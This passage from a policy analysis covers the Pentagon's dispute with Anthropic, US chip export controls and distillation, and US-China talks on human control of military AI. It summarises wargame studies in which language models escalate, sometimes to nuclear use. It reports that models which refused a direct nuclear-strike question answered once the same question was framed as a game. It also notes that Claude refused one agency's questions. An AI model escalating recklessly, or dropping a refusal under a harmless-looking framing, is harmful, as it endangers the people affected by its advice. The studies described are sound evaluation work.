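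Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress, that Anthropic wanted two exceptions. It did not want the military to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, because it thought current models were too unreliable and would therefore endanger American troops and civilians. It also refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans, which it called a violation of fundamental rights.

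The two limits need different defences. The first is like a manufacturer's warning that an engine will fail above a certain temperature, and the manufacturer probably knows best. The second is a moral and political judgement, on which Anthropic has no special expertise. Anthropic defends it by arguing that a private company may decline to sell a service and that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind.

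The Pentagon's main objection is that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful operations. Emil Michael, its head of research, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He argued that this made Anthropic a supply chain risk, because many of the Pentagon's suppliers make weapons and could not use its products. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic says it sought, and the Pentagon's use of Claude in the Iran war fits Anthropic's account better.

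On 27 February 2026, after talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced he would label the company a supply-chain risk. The government normally reserves that label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Hegseth also gave the Pentagon six months to remove Anthropic's products, and on 3 March he issued formal decisions under two laws. The government also told military contractors they could not do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

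Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. She wrote that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" (Dent, 2026, *Judge rules that the Pentagon's Anthropic ban was 'illegal and baseless'*). She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier but permanently blocked the wider measures, including the order to contractors about unrelated business (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

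On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the decision under the second law. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable to fear that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle. They held that this law, unlike the one in California, does not require the supplier to have hostile intentions, though the dissenting judge thought it does.

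The evidence was weaker than the ruling suggests. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery, and Anthropic had fixed the refusals. But courts usually defer to the government on national security, and the fear of refusal has some basis, since any model with built-in limits might apply them wrongly in combat.

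Under the two rulings, contractors can use Claude in their civilian business but risk breaking their contracts if they use it in defence work.

The Pentagon said in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than seven months after Hegseth's announcement and well past his deadline. Analysts had used Claude throughout that period, including on Iran, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was an urgent danger. Kahn, a former defence official who researches trust in AI, told the BBC that the delay shows such systems "are not just plug and play". The delay also casts doubt on the plan to install new models within 30 days.

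Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

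## The proposal to limit China's access to chips and models

The United States can try to slow China's military adoption of AI as well as speed up its own. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The reasoning is that with fewer chips China will have less compute, so its models will be weaker or it will run fewer copies of them, and the PLA will take longer to put AI to military use.

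The controls apply to the whole country because American officials saw no way to restrict its military alone. Military-civil fusion gives the PLA access to the best commercial technology in China, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). A chip bought by an online shop may therefore end up in military use, so the controls can fail anywhere in the economy.

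### How much compute a weapon needs

The least reliable part of the proposal is the assumption that limiting China's models will limit its weapons. The Chinese satellite company Chang Guang trained an image-analysis model on just 16 of Nvidia's A800 chips, according to a CNBC report summarized in Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*. CNBC linked the company's satellites to Iranian surveillance of American bases. The A800 is a slowed-down version of a 2020 chip, and Nvidia says it has not sold any since 2023. Export controls cannot keep so few old chips out of a country as large as China.

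Running a finished model takes even less. A drone can recognize a truck using a small onboard chip, which may be hard to tell from the chips in cars and phones. Much of what the PLA asked companies for in 2023 and 2024, such as software to classify sonar signals or spot camouflaged soldiers, is probably closer to Chang Guang's model than to a frontier model.

An agent that uses a large model to search thousands of networks for flaws needs a great deal of compute, and so would command software that compares plans by simulating a battle many times. Asia Financial's *ByteDance, Alibaba 'Looking to Place Big Orders' For Nvidia's H200* reports that organizations affiliated with China's military have tried to get Nvidia's powerful H200 through unofficial sellers, so they evidently have some use for such chips. Export controls might therefore delay a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, though they are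 unlikely to delay the development of a better torpedo.

### Four years of changing rules

The first rules had technical flaws. Officials underestimated what a company could do with many weaker chips, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. They also relied too heavily on limiting how fast chips exchange data, which a manufacturer could understate or let customers adjust after the sale. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre processor, although the controls had aimed to hold Chinese factories at 14 to 16. (Smaller numbers mean more advanced manufacturing.)

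The Biden administration tightened the rules that October. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Trump blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then lifted the ban in return for 15% of the revenue, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025). In December he said he would allow sales of the H200, which is almost six times as powerful, in return for 25% of the revenue.

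The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect on 15 January. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, now judges H200 applications case by case, whereas it previously refused them by default. The exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for their chips, and an American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. China may receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers do.

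Half is a generous limit. By May, the department had approved exports of 879,868 advanced chips to Chinese companies, according to congressional records cited in RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026).

Far fewer seem to have arrived, this time because Beijing held them up. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s are sitting in Hong Kong because China has not approved large imports (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, CNA). Several big internet companies have received about 10,000 each. Chinese companies do want the chip, and by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier.

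Nvidia then said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping H200-class chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The company gave no reason. Five days earlier Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive over affairs, including one with a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later.

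### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could apparently rent them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and neighbouring countries bought the chips and sold computing time to Chinese customers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised that selling computing time fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user.

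Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of compute. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The department also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers diversion likely. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express's *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

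The threshold equals about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is far too few to train a frontier model, but enough to train more than 40 models like Chang Guang's at once.

The way the department counts chips may also leave a gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the department adds up the chips at one data centre, or at several that work together as a single system. Training a large model requires chips that work together, but separate copies of a finished model can run at unconnected sites. A Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 chips at each of ten such sites and use all 7,000 to look for software flaws.

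### The bills before Congress

Three chip bills are close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval the bills needed, approved them on 3 December. Congress has not yet published or voted on the final text.

For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation beyond the H200. It would also give Congress a say over licences for weaker chips. Brian Mast, who sponsored the House version, compares it to the rules for selling weapons abroad. His committee approved it 42 to 2 in January, over the objections of the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

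The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some means of tracking their location or inventory. The Match Act covers chipmaking machines, most of which come from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. American officials would first negotiate with those allies and then impose controls on foreign companies. Negotiators have softened one part of the bill, so that companies like the Dutch firm ASML would need permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

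The Match Act may matter most in the long run, because chipmaking machines are harder to smuggle than chips. A country that can't buy chips can smuggle some, but it would struggle to secretly bring in enough of the huge, delicate machines that print them, or the engineers who keep those machines running.

### Smuggling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December that he believed computers containing the company's chips "are being smuggled" into China, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He blamed a supply chain in which the smuggler may be a customer of a customer's customer. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia has found no proof against Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Nvidia has stopped selling to Megaspeed, and the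 Justice Department is investigating. Megaspeed says it obeys the law.

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. In the largest known case, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. At $300,000 per eight-chip server, roughly the Chinese price of an H200 machine in late 2025, that would be about 67,000 chips. The Commerce Department licensed 13 times as many in six months. If China let in all the licensed chips, smuggling on that scale would be a minor source of chips.

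Researchers have also found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models which suggest that their makers trained them on Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express. This evidence is useful because it comes from the models and not from anonymous officials. But the patterns presumably can't show whether the chips were smuggled into Shanghai or rented in Malaysia, and renting them there was at least arguably legal until November.

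### Distillation

A company without enough chips can also learn from a rival's model. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, such as programming problems, and trains a weaker model to give similar answers. This gives the developer worked examples that would otherwise take a lot of compute or expert labour to produce. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

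Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 per account, which a keen programmer might send in a few weeks, so individual accounts might not have looked unusual. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a House committee, according to Just Security.

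Anthropic can count the exchanges on its own servers, but it can't see how much they improved the other companies' models. If each answer ran to 1,000 words, the total would be 16 billion words, far too few to replace the trillions that a large model learns from in its basic training. The answers could still have helped a lot at the later stage, when developers teach a model to reason, write code and use tools, because a modest number of good examples makes a big difference there.

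Chip controls don't directly prevent distillation, but Anthropic argues that they would make it harder because a company still needs a certain amount of compute to learn from another model's answers. Anthropic also wants Congress to state clearly that such "distillation attacks" are illegal.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic made its broader case for export controls in *2028*, a May 2026 paper that describes two possible futures. In one, the United States stops the smuggling, renting and distillation, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, it does not, and Chinese companies stay within a few months of American ones or overtake them. Anthropic described the American lead at the time as "at least several months", so 12 to 24 months is what it thinks tighter controls could achieve.

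The case depends on several assumptions. Anthropic expects AI that can transform economies and armies to arrive by 2028. It treats compute as the most important ingredient, and expects a lead to grow because better models help to design their successors. It also thinks a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Like Mulchandani, Anthropic objects to the word "race", but it urges quick action because the chance to act may soon pass.

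Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce only 4% of Nvidia's total processing performance in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The estimate comes from an outside analysis of the two companies' product plans, not their actual deliveries. Huawei's share would fall from 4% to 2% if Nvidia's output doubled in 2027 and Huawei's stayed the same. The comparison also leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves. Anthropic also cites an estimate from another study that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry.

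A simple calculation shows what such a ratio might be worth. Suppose the leader has $R$ times as much useful compute as the follower, meaning the number of chips multiplied by how efficiently its developers use them. If the follower's useful compute doubles every $T$ months, it can match the leader's present model after

$$T \log_2 R$$

months. With $R = 11$ and $T = 6$ the delay is about 21 months, and with $T = 3$ it is about ten. Anthropic's 12 to 24 months would follow if $T$ were between three and a half and seven, which is not absurd. The same formula also shows how expensive time is. Halving China's compute delays it by only one doubling, or $T$ months, however large the gap already is.

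The formula does not fit the present well. Going by public models, the gap in late 2026 was about three months. With $T = 6$, that implies the United States had only 1.4 times as much useful compute as China, and hardly anyone believes its advantage in chips is so small. Either Chinese companies are making up the difference by smuggling, renting and distillation, as Anthropic says, or good models depend less on chips than Anthropic thinks. The November rule should help settle which explanation is right. If Chinese models stayed close because of rented chips, the gap should widen noticeably in 2027.

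Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policy. It competes with the companies it accuses, and a law against distillation would protect its product. It also needs enormous numbers of chips, which may be easier to get if Chinese buyers can't bid for them. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* points out that the paper came out during Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls.

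### Jeffrey Ding's reply

Ding answered within about two weeks with *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter, ChinAI. He compares the company to a church and questions seven of its assumptions, including its forecast of when AI will be smarter than almost all humans. Ding has heard since 2017 that such AI is two years away. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected it in 2026 or 2027, and the new paper's date is 2028.

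Ding's more important objection is that militaries adopt new technology slowly. His research on electricity found that it changed armed forces over decades, and mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. Anthropic's figure of "weeks" comes from a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where he thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States if their models were equally good. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

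If Ding is right about the pace, export controls do more harm and bring less benefit. He accepts that controls may hold China back for a while, but they also push it to build its own advanced chip industry and rearrange its supply chains so that later controls have no effect. A Chinese chip industry that matures in 2036 matters to a government that expects AI to change war in the late 2030s, even if a government that expects the decisive moment in 2028 can ignore it. Ding adds that tighter chip controls would damage cooperation with China on safety, which Anthropic says it wants.

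Ding is most convincing about weapons and least convincing about hacking, because an agency can use a new model for hacking almost at once. He concedes "some validity" to the fear that China's government would have had first access to a Chinese model like Mythos, because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might require a company to tell the authorities what its model found. His joke about AI that is always two years away is also a weak guide to a period when models have improved so quickly. He gives little space to the possibility that AI will speed up its own development, which would make a short lead valuable.

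### The case for selling

Nvidia argues that selling chips to China serves American interests better than withholding them. Huang said in August 2025 that about half the world's AI researchers are in China, and that the United States should want them to build on American technology. Another argument is that keeping Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* treats this as the strongest argument against the controls. Supporters of sales also say the revenue funds research that keeps American companies ahead. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, has defended controlled sales of the H200 as good for the "American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to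 China* (2026).

Nvidia gains from this policy. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated in 2025 that the Chinese market was worth $50 billion a year and would grow by half annually.

The revenue argument has weakened as Nvidia has grown. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, its licensed sales of H200-class chips to China were $2.4 billion, about 2% of its total sales. Huang's figures imply a Chinese market of $75 billion for 2026, but even that would equal only about 16% of Nvidia's current revenue. Nvidia earned $65 billion in profit in one quarter, so it can pay for its research without sales to China.

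Beijing's behaviour is the best evidence on Chinese substitutes, and it suggests that American chips do not make China less eager to develop its own. Otherwise its government would have little reason to keep 600,000 of them waiting in Hong Kong. According to a July report in The Information that CNA cites, officials planned to allow in fewer than 200,000 H200s for training models, and wanted companies to run the finished models on Chinese chips where possible. Beijing would then use American chips for the work that Chinese ones do badly and save the rest of the market for Huawei. This would give the United States little influence, because China is careful not to depend on a supplier that could cut it off.

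This doesn't show that the controls were harmless. China was spending heavily on its chip industry years before 2022, but the controls gave private companies, which had preferred Nvidia's chips, a reason to help Huawei succeed. The United States can't undo that by resuming sales, since Chinese buyers have seen it change the rules several times in two years.

### What the time is for

Rhodium Group's *All In* described the October 2023 controls as a bet that time and innovation favour the United States. The bet succeeds only if Americans use the time well.

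Fixing software is the best candidate for making use of a delay. With access to Mythos, Mozilla fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in its Firefox browser in one month as in an average month of 2025, according to Anthropic. Each month that Chinese hackers lack a comparable model gives developers more time to make such repairs and utilities like Littleton's more time to install them. Even a six-month delay is valuable for this purpose, and the compute needed is large enough for controls to matter.

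Extra time is worth much less for weapons, because armies take years to build a new model into a weapon and many weapons need little compute.

Controls on chipmaking machines and the largest computing clusters are therefore easier to justify on military grounds than a ban on every useful chip. They also become less effective as China learns to do without American suppliers, so the United States would have to fix flaws in the controls early.

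## Agreements on how armed forces may use AI

Fielding AI faster and limiting China's chips are both meant to help the United States deter or win a war. Neither does much to prevent an unintended war, which military AI could make more likely. The US and Chinese governments have reached several understandings about this danger, most recently in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but they have put little in writing and describe some of what they agreed differently.

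### A crisis at sea

CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI*, a 2023 study from a Washington research institute, identifies five ways military AI could raise the risk of war. Small improvements could add up to a Chinese military advantage. AI could also change how leaders get information and make decisions, how uncrewed weapons behave, what each side can see, and how well its command networks hold up.

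Several of these could combine in a crisis, for example if China announced a quarantine of Taiwan and an American destroyer escorted a tanker towards the island.

1. A Chinese surveillance drone loses its radio link and heads for a preset meeting point. Its route happens to pass over the destroyer. The ship's software has rarely seen a drone do this and labels it a probable attack. At 300 knots and ten nautical miles away, the drone will arrive in two minutes. The captain shoots it down.
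2. Chinese commanders know only that the Americans have destroyed an unarmed drone without warning. American aircraft are also broadcasting false radar signals to hide the tanker. Chinese software mistakes these for four more warships and reports that a large operation has begun.
3. The software recommends a missile strike and shows the chance of a hit falling every minute as the ships move. Chinese officers would normally consult a committee, but they think they have six minutes. They approve the strike, and a missile hits the destroyer.
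4. The Americans bomb the radars and communications that guide Chinese missiles. Some of those networks may also carry orders to China's nuclear forces, so leaders in Beijing can't tell whether the Americans want to protect their ships or disarm China. They move nuclear missiles out of their bases. American satellites see this, and analysts in Washington wonder whether China is about to launch.

A person approved every shot in this story, but with bad information and very little time. If each exchange of fire takes ten minutes and getting the right officials on the telephone takes two hours, the two sides will have had 12 exchanges before anyone talks.

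AI could also have prevented the crisis. Better sensors might have shown that the four warships did not exist, and faster analysis can give officers more time to think. But an officer who expects the enemy to shoot first will probably use that time to shoot sooner.

The best-known example used to argue for keeping people in charge of nuclear decisions is Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty in September 1983 when a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. He had the same data as the computer but judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

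A government might still see a reason to automate. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites recent experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that a nuclear threat may be more believable when backed by an automated system, because leaders then have less chance to withdraw it.

### Wargames with language models

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments that tested how language models behave in such crises. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put several models in charge of invented countries. Most escalated, often suddenly, and a few games ended in nuclear use. In the other experiment, by Lamparth and colleagues, models playing a US-China crisis could be more aggressive than national security experts.

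Payne, of King's College London, ran longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players simultaneously chose an action from a list ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each also announced an intention, which could be a lie. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a harsher one and told only that player it was an accident, much as only the Chinese knew about the lost radio link in the imaginary crisis.

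Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down. No model made a concession or withdrew, although some reduced the violence. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Results depended heavily on whether a game had a deadline. Claude won every open-ended game against the other models but only a third of the timed ones, while GPT-5.2 won none of the open-ended games and three-quarters of the timed ones. Testing either model only in slow crises would therefore have revealed little about how it would behave in a fast one.

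Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, ran many more trials of a simpler test. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the wording and the country the model was advising. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

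The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers chose threats. Gemini recommended actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

The models were also inconsistent, with all five answers agreeing on only 43% of the escalation prompts. In one example, Meta's Llama recommended threatening conventional force in four answers and using it in one, so a commander who asked only once could have received either recommendation.

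The language of a prompt can also change a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear-armed country facing a rival with only conventional forces, and varied only the prompt's language. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English, according to Jensen and colleagues. Several refused to answer when asked directly about a strike, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. A refusal in a test is therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse in a military headquarters, where the request might look like routine planning.

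These experiments are weaker evidence about real command systems. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A model is more likely to summarize reports or draft options than to make that decision. Jensen and colleagues did not define correct answers, so a rate of 23% isn't necessarily too high. A model that identifies a scenario as a wargame may also simply be choosing moves to win it. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, although an army that takes years to adopt software may still be using old ones.

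The results matter most for work that models might do, such as drafting a president's list of options. If the model never considers withdrawal, the president may not see that option. The PLA has bought software built on models from DeepSeek, and in Jensen's test a DeepSeek model threatened nuclear force in 20% of its answers. There is no public evidence that the PLA uses such software for nuclear planning. A more useful experiment would give officers a model's advice and measure whether it made their decisions better or worse.

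### From Lima to Shenzhen

Presidents Biden and Xi reached the first understanding in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House said they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China's official summary made the same point. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

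The Lima statement was probably easy for both countries to accept, since few leaders want to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But it is narrow, because people can keep control of those weapons and still be misled by AI. In the imaginary crisis, they would have kept control throughout while relying on false information from software about what the other side was doing.

Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, they formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' accounts match, except that the US government calls the technology "super intelligence". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the countries would use the channel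 to alert each other to serious incidents and the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel therefore seems better suited to handling accidents with frontier models than to use by naval commanders.

The accounts differ on military communications. Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reported that the two armed forces agreed to sign, "as soon as possible", a memorandum on crisis prevention and communication. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributed this to both governments, but the memorandum is not in the White House's list of results, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). World Journal reported that the Pentagon had not confirmed the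 agreement by 27 September.

China had proposed the memorandum. Kommersant, citing the *South China Morning Post*'s sources, reported that by mid-November the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much it should cover. Chinese and US military officials had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, but neither government appears to have announced a signing by early December.

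Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying in the same interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails".

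China's account is vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it mentions no rule for armed forces. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the understanding Bessent described.

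| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, Lima, 2024 | People must control any decision to use them | The same |
| AI talks and incident channel, Washington, September 2026 | Both agreed | The same |
| Military crisis memorandum, Washington, September 2026 | Missing from the White House's list | To be signed as soon as possible |
| Military AI, Shenzhen, November 2026 | People involved in military decisions; no autonomy for major actions | AI always under human control; no military rule |

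Xi may well have agreed to what Treasury Secretary Bessent described, because it resembles Xi's public statements. But Chinese officers have no text telling them what the understanding requires, and American officers have only a television interview with Bessent. The commitment made in Lima is narrower but firmer, because both governments put it in writing.

### What China says about autonomous weapons

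China's public position is that people must stay in control of weapons that use AI, and its defence ministry's spokesman repeated this in March 2026. At UN talks in Geneva in April 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but did not propose banning their development.

China's definition of such weapons was extremely narrow. It listed five features:

- The weapon is lethal.
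- No person intervenes at any point during its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It learns on its own and can go beyond what people expect.

Hardly any army would want a weapon like that. A swarm that finds and attacks targets on its own would fall outside the definition if its operator could shut it down. China could therefore support the ban and still build most of the autonomous weapons that worry other countries.

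The United States has opposed a new treaty and in 2023 promoted a voluntary declaration on responsible military AI, which China did not join. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in Spain signed a statement of principles, but the United States and China both refused. Neither country has accepted a rule that would stop it from building something it wants, so their positions at these meetings are closer than their public criticism suggests.

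Some American analysts doubt China's sincerity because PLA officers write about faster and more autonomous attacks. China could raise much the same doubt about the Pentagon, whose rules let some weapons choose targets without a person approving each shot.

Chinese officials also complain that the United States asks for cooperation while trying to hold China back. After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two presidents had agreed that their countries should use their strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other", and that neither should seek "unilateral absolute advantage" (Global Times' *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-US relationship*). On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and China's foreign and commerce ministries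 objected.

Bessent says competition has "nothing to do with" keeping a person involved in major operations. He is right that a country can restrict chip sales and still want to avoid an accidental war. But China can punish the United States by cutting off military communications, as it did in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore them, but they have made little use of them since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

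### Hard cases for the Shenzhen wording

Bessent's phrases differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of route, while "major military actions" might exclude most attacks. "Launched" covers only the start of an operation. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike.

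The answer matters greatly for drone swarms. Suppose an officer orders 200 drones to destroy the air defences around a port, and the drones choose which radars and launchers to hit. This would satisfy the loosest version of the rule, because a person ordered the operation. Under a strict rule requiring human approval of each attack, a single operator would have three seconds for each decision if the drones found their targets over ten minutes. Jamming might also prevent the drones from sending requests for approval. An army that accepted the strict rule would have to give up much of what it wants from swarms.

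Missile defence is the best argument against a strict rule. An anti-ship missile flying at one kilometre a second takes 25 seconds to hit a ship after coming over the horizon 25 kilometres away. A crew may have to switch its defences to automatic beforehand or lose the ship. Shooting down a missile hardly seems a "major" action, but the same system could mistake an airliner or a crewed fighter for a missile, and shooting it down could start a war. People make the useful decisions earlier, when they set where the system may fire, what it may fire at and when it will be turned off.

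A different problem arises when a commander approves a list of targets without checking it. If software recommends 100 targets and the commander has half an hour to review them, each gets 18 seconds. Signing the list satisfies even the strictest version of the rule, because a person has approved every strike, but the software has effectively made the decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

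Human control therefore requires that the person signing off understands what the system is likely to do, has the time and evidence to judge it, and can refuse without being punished for the delay. An army could test whether this review works by hiding ten known mistakes in a list of 100 targets during an exercise. Catching nine would show that the commander is checking the list effectively, while catching only one would mean the army needs shorter lists, more reviewers or more time. Officers can check fixed sites such as radar stations weeks in advance, so they would not need to review every target on the day.

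### What is "major", and who could check?

Neither government has publicly defined a major action. The number of weapons is a poor measure because a swarm of 200 drones clearing mines is less dangerous than one drone firing at a coast guard ship. A blockade could consist of hundreds of minor actions, and a hacking tool could cut off a city's electricity without firing anything.

A definition based on targets would be more useful. The two countries might agree, for example, that a person must approve each attack on the other's territory, crewed ships and aircraft, warning satellites or nuclear command networks. This would cover most of the ways a crisis could become a large war, and still allow automatic defence against missiles. A person could still approve an attack because of false data, as the Chinese officers did in the imaginary crisis.

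Checking compliance would be much harder than writing the definition. Neither government has announced any inspections, and neither is likely to show the other its targeting software. Each could keep tamper-proof records of who approved an attack and release some of them after an accident, but the records would show only that an officer pressed a button, not whether he looked at the evidence first. Restraint between rivals depends on detecting cheating early enough to respond, and a country might not detect violations of this kind of agreement until war had begun.

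The understanding still has some value, because both armies have their own reasons to comply with parts of it, such as not wanting their weapons to start a war without orders. But a country that thought it was losing might let its weapons act without human approval, and the other country would probably not find out in time.

Rules are easier to check when they cover behaviour that both sides can see. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit dangerous manoeuvres between their ships and aircraft, and their navies met regularly to discuss complaints. China and the United States signed memoranda in 2014 on encounters at sea and on notifying each other of major military activities, and added rules for encounters in the air in 2015.

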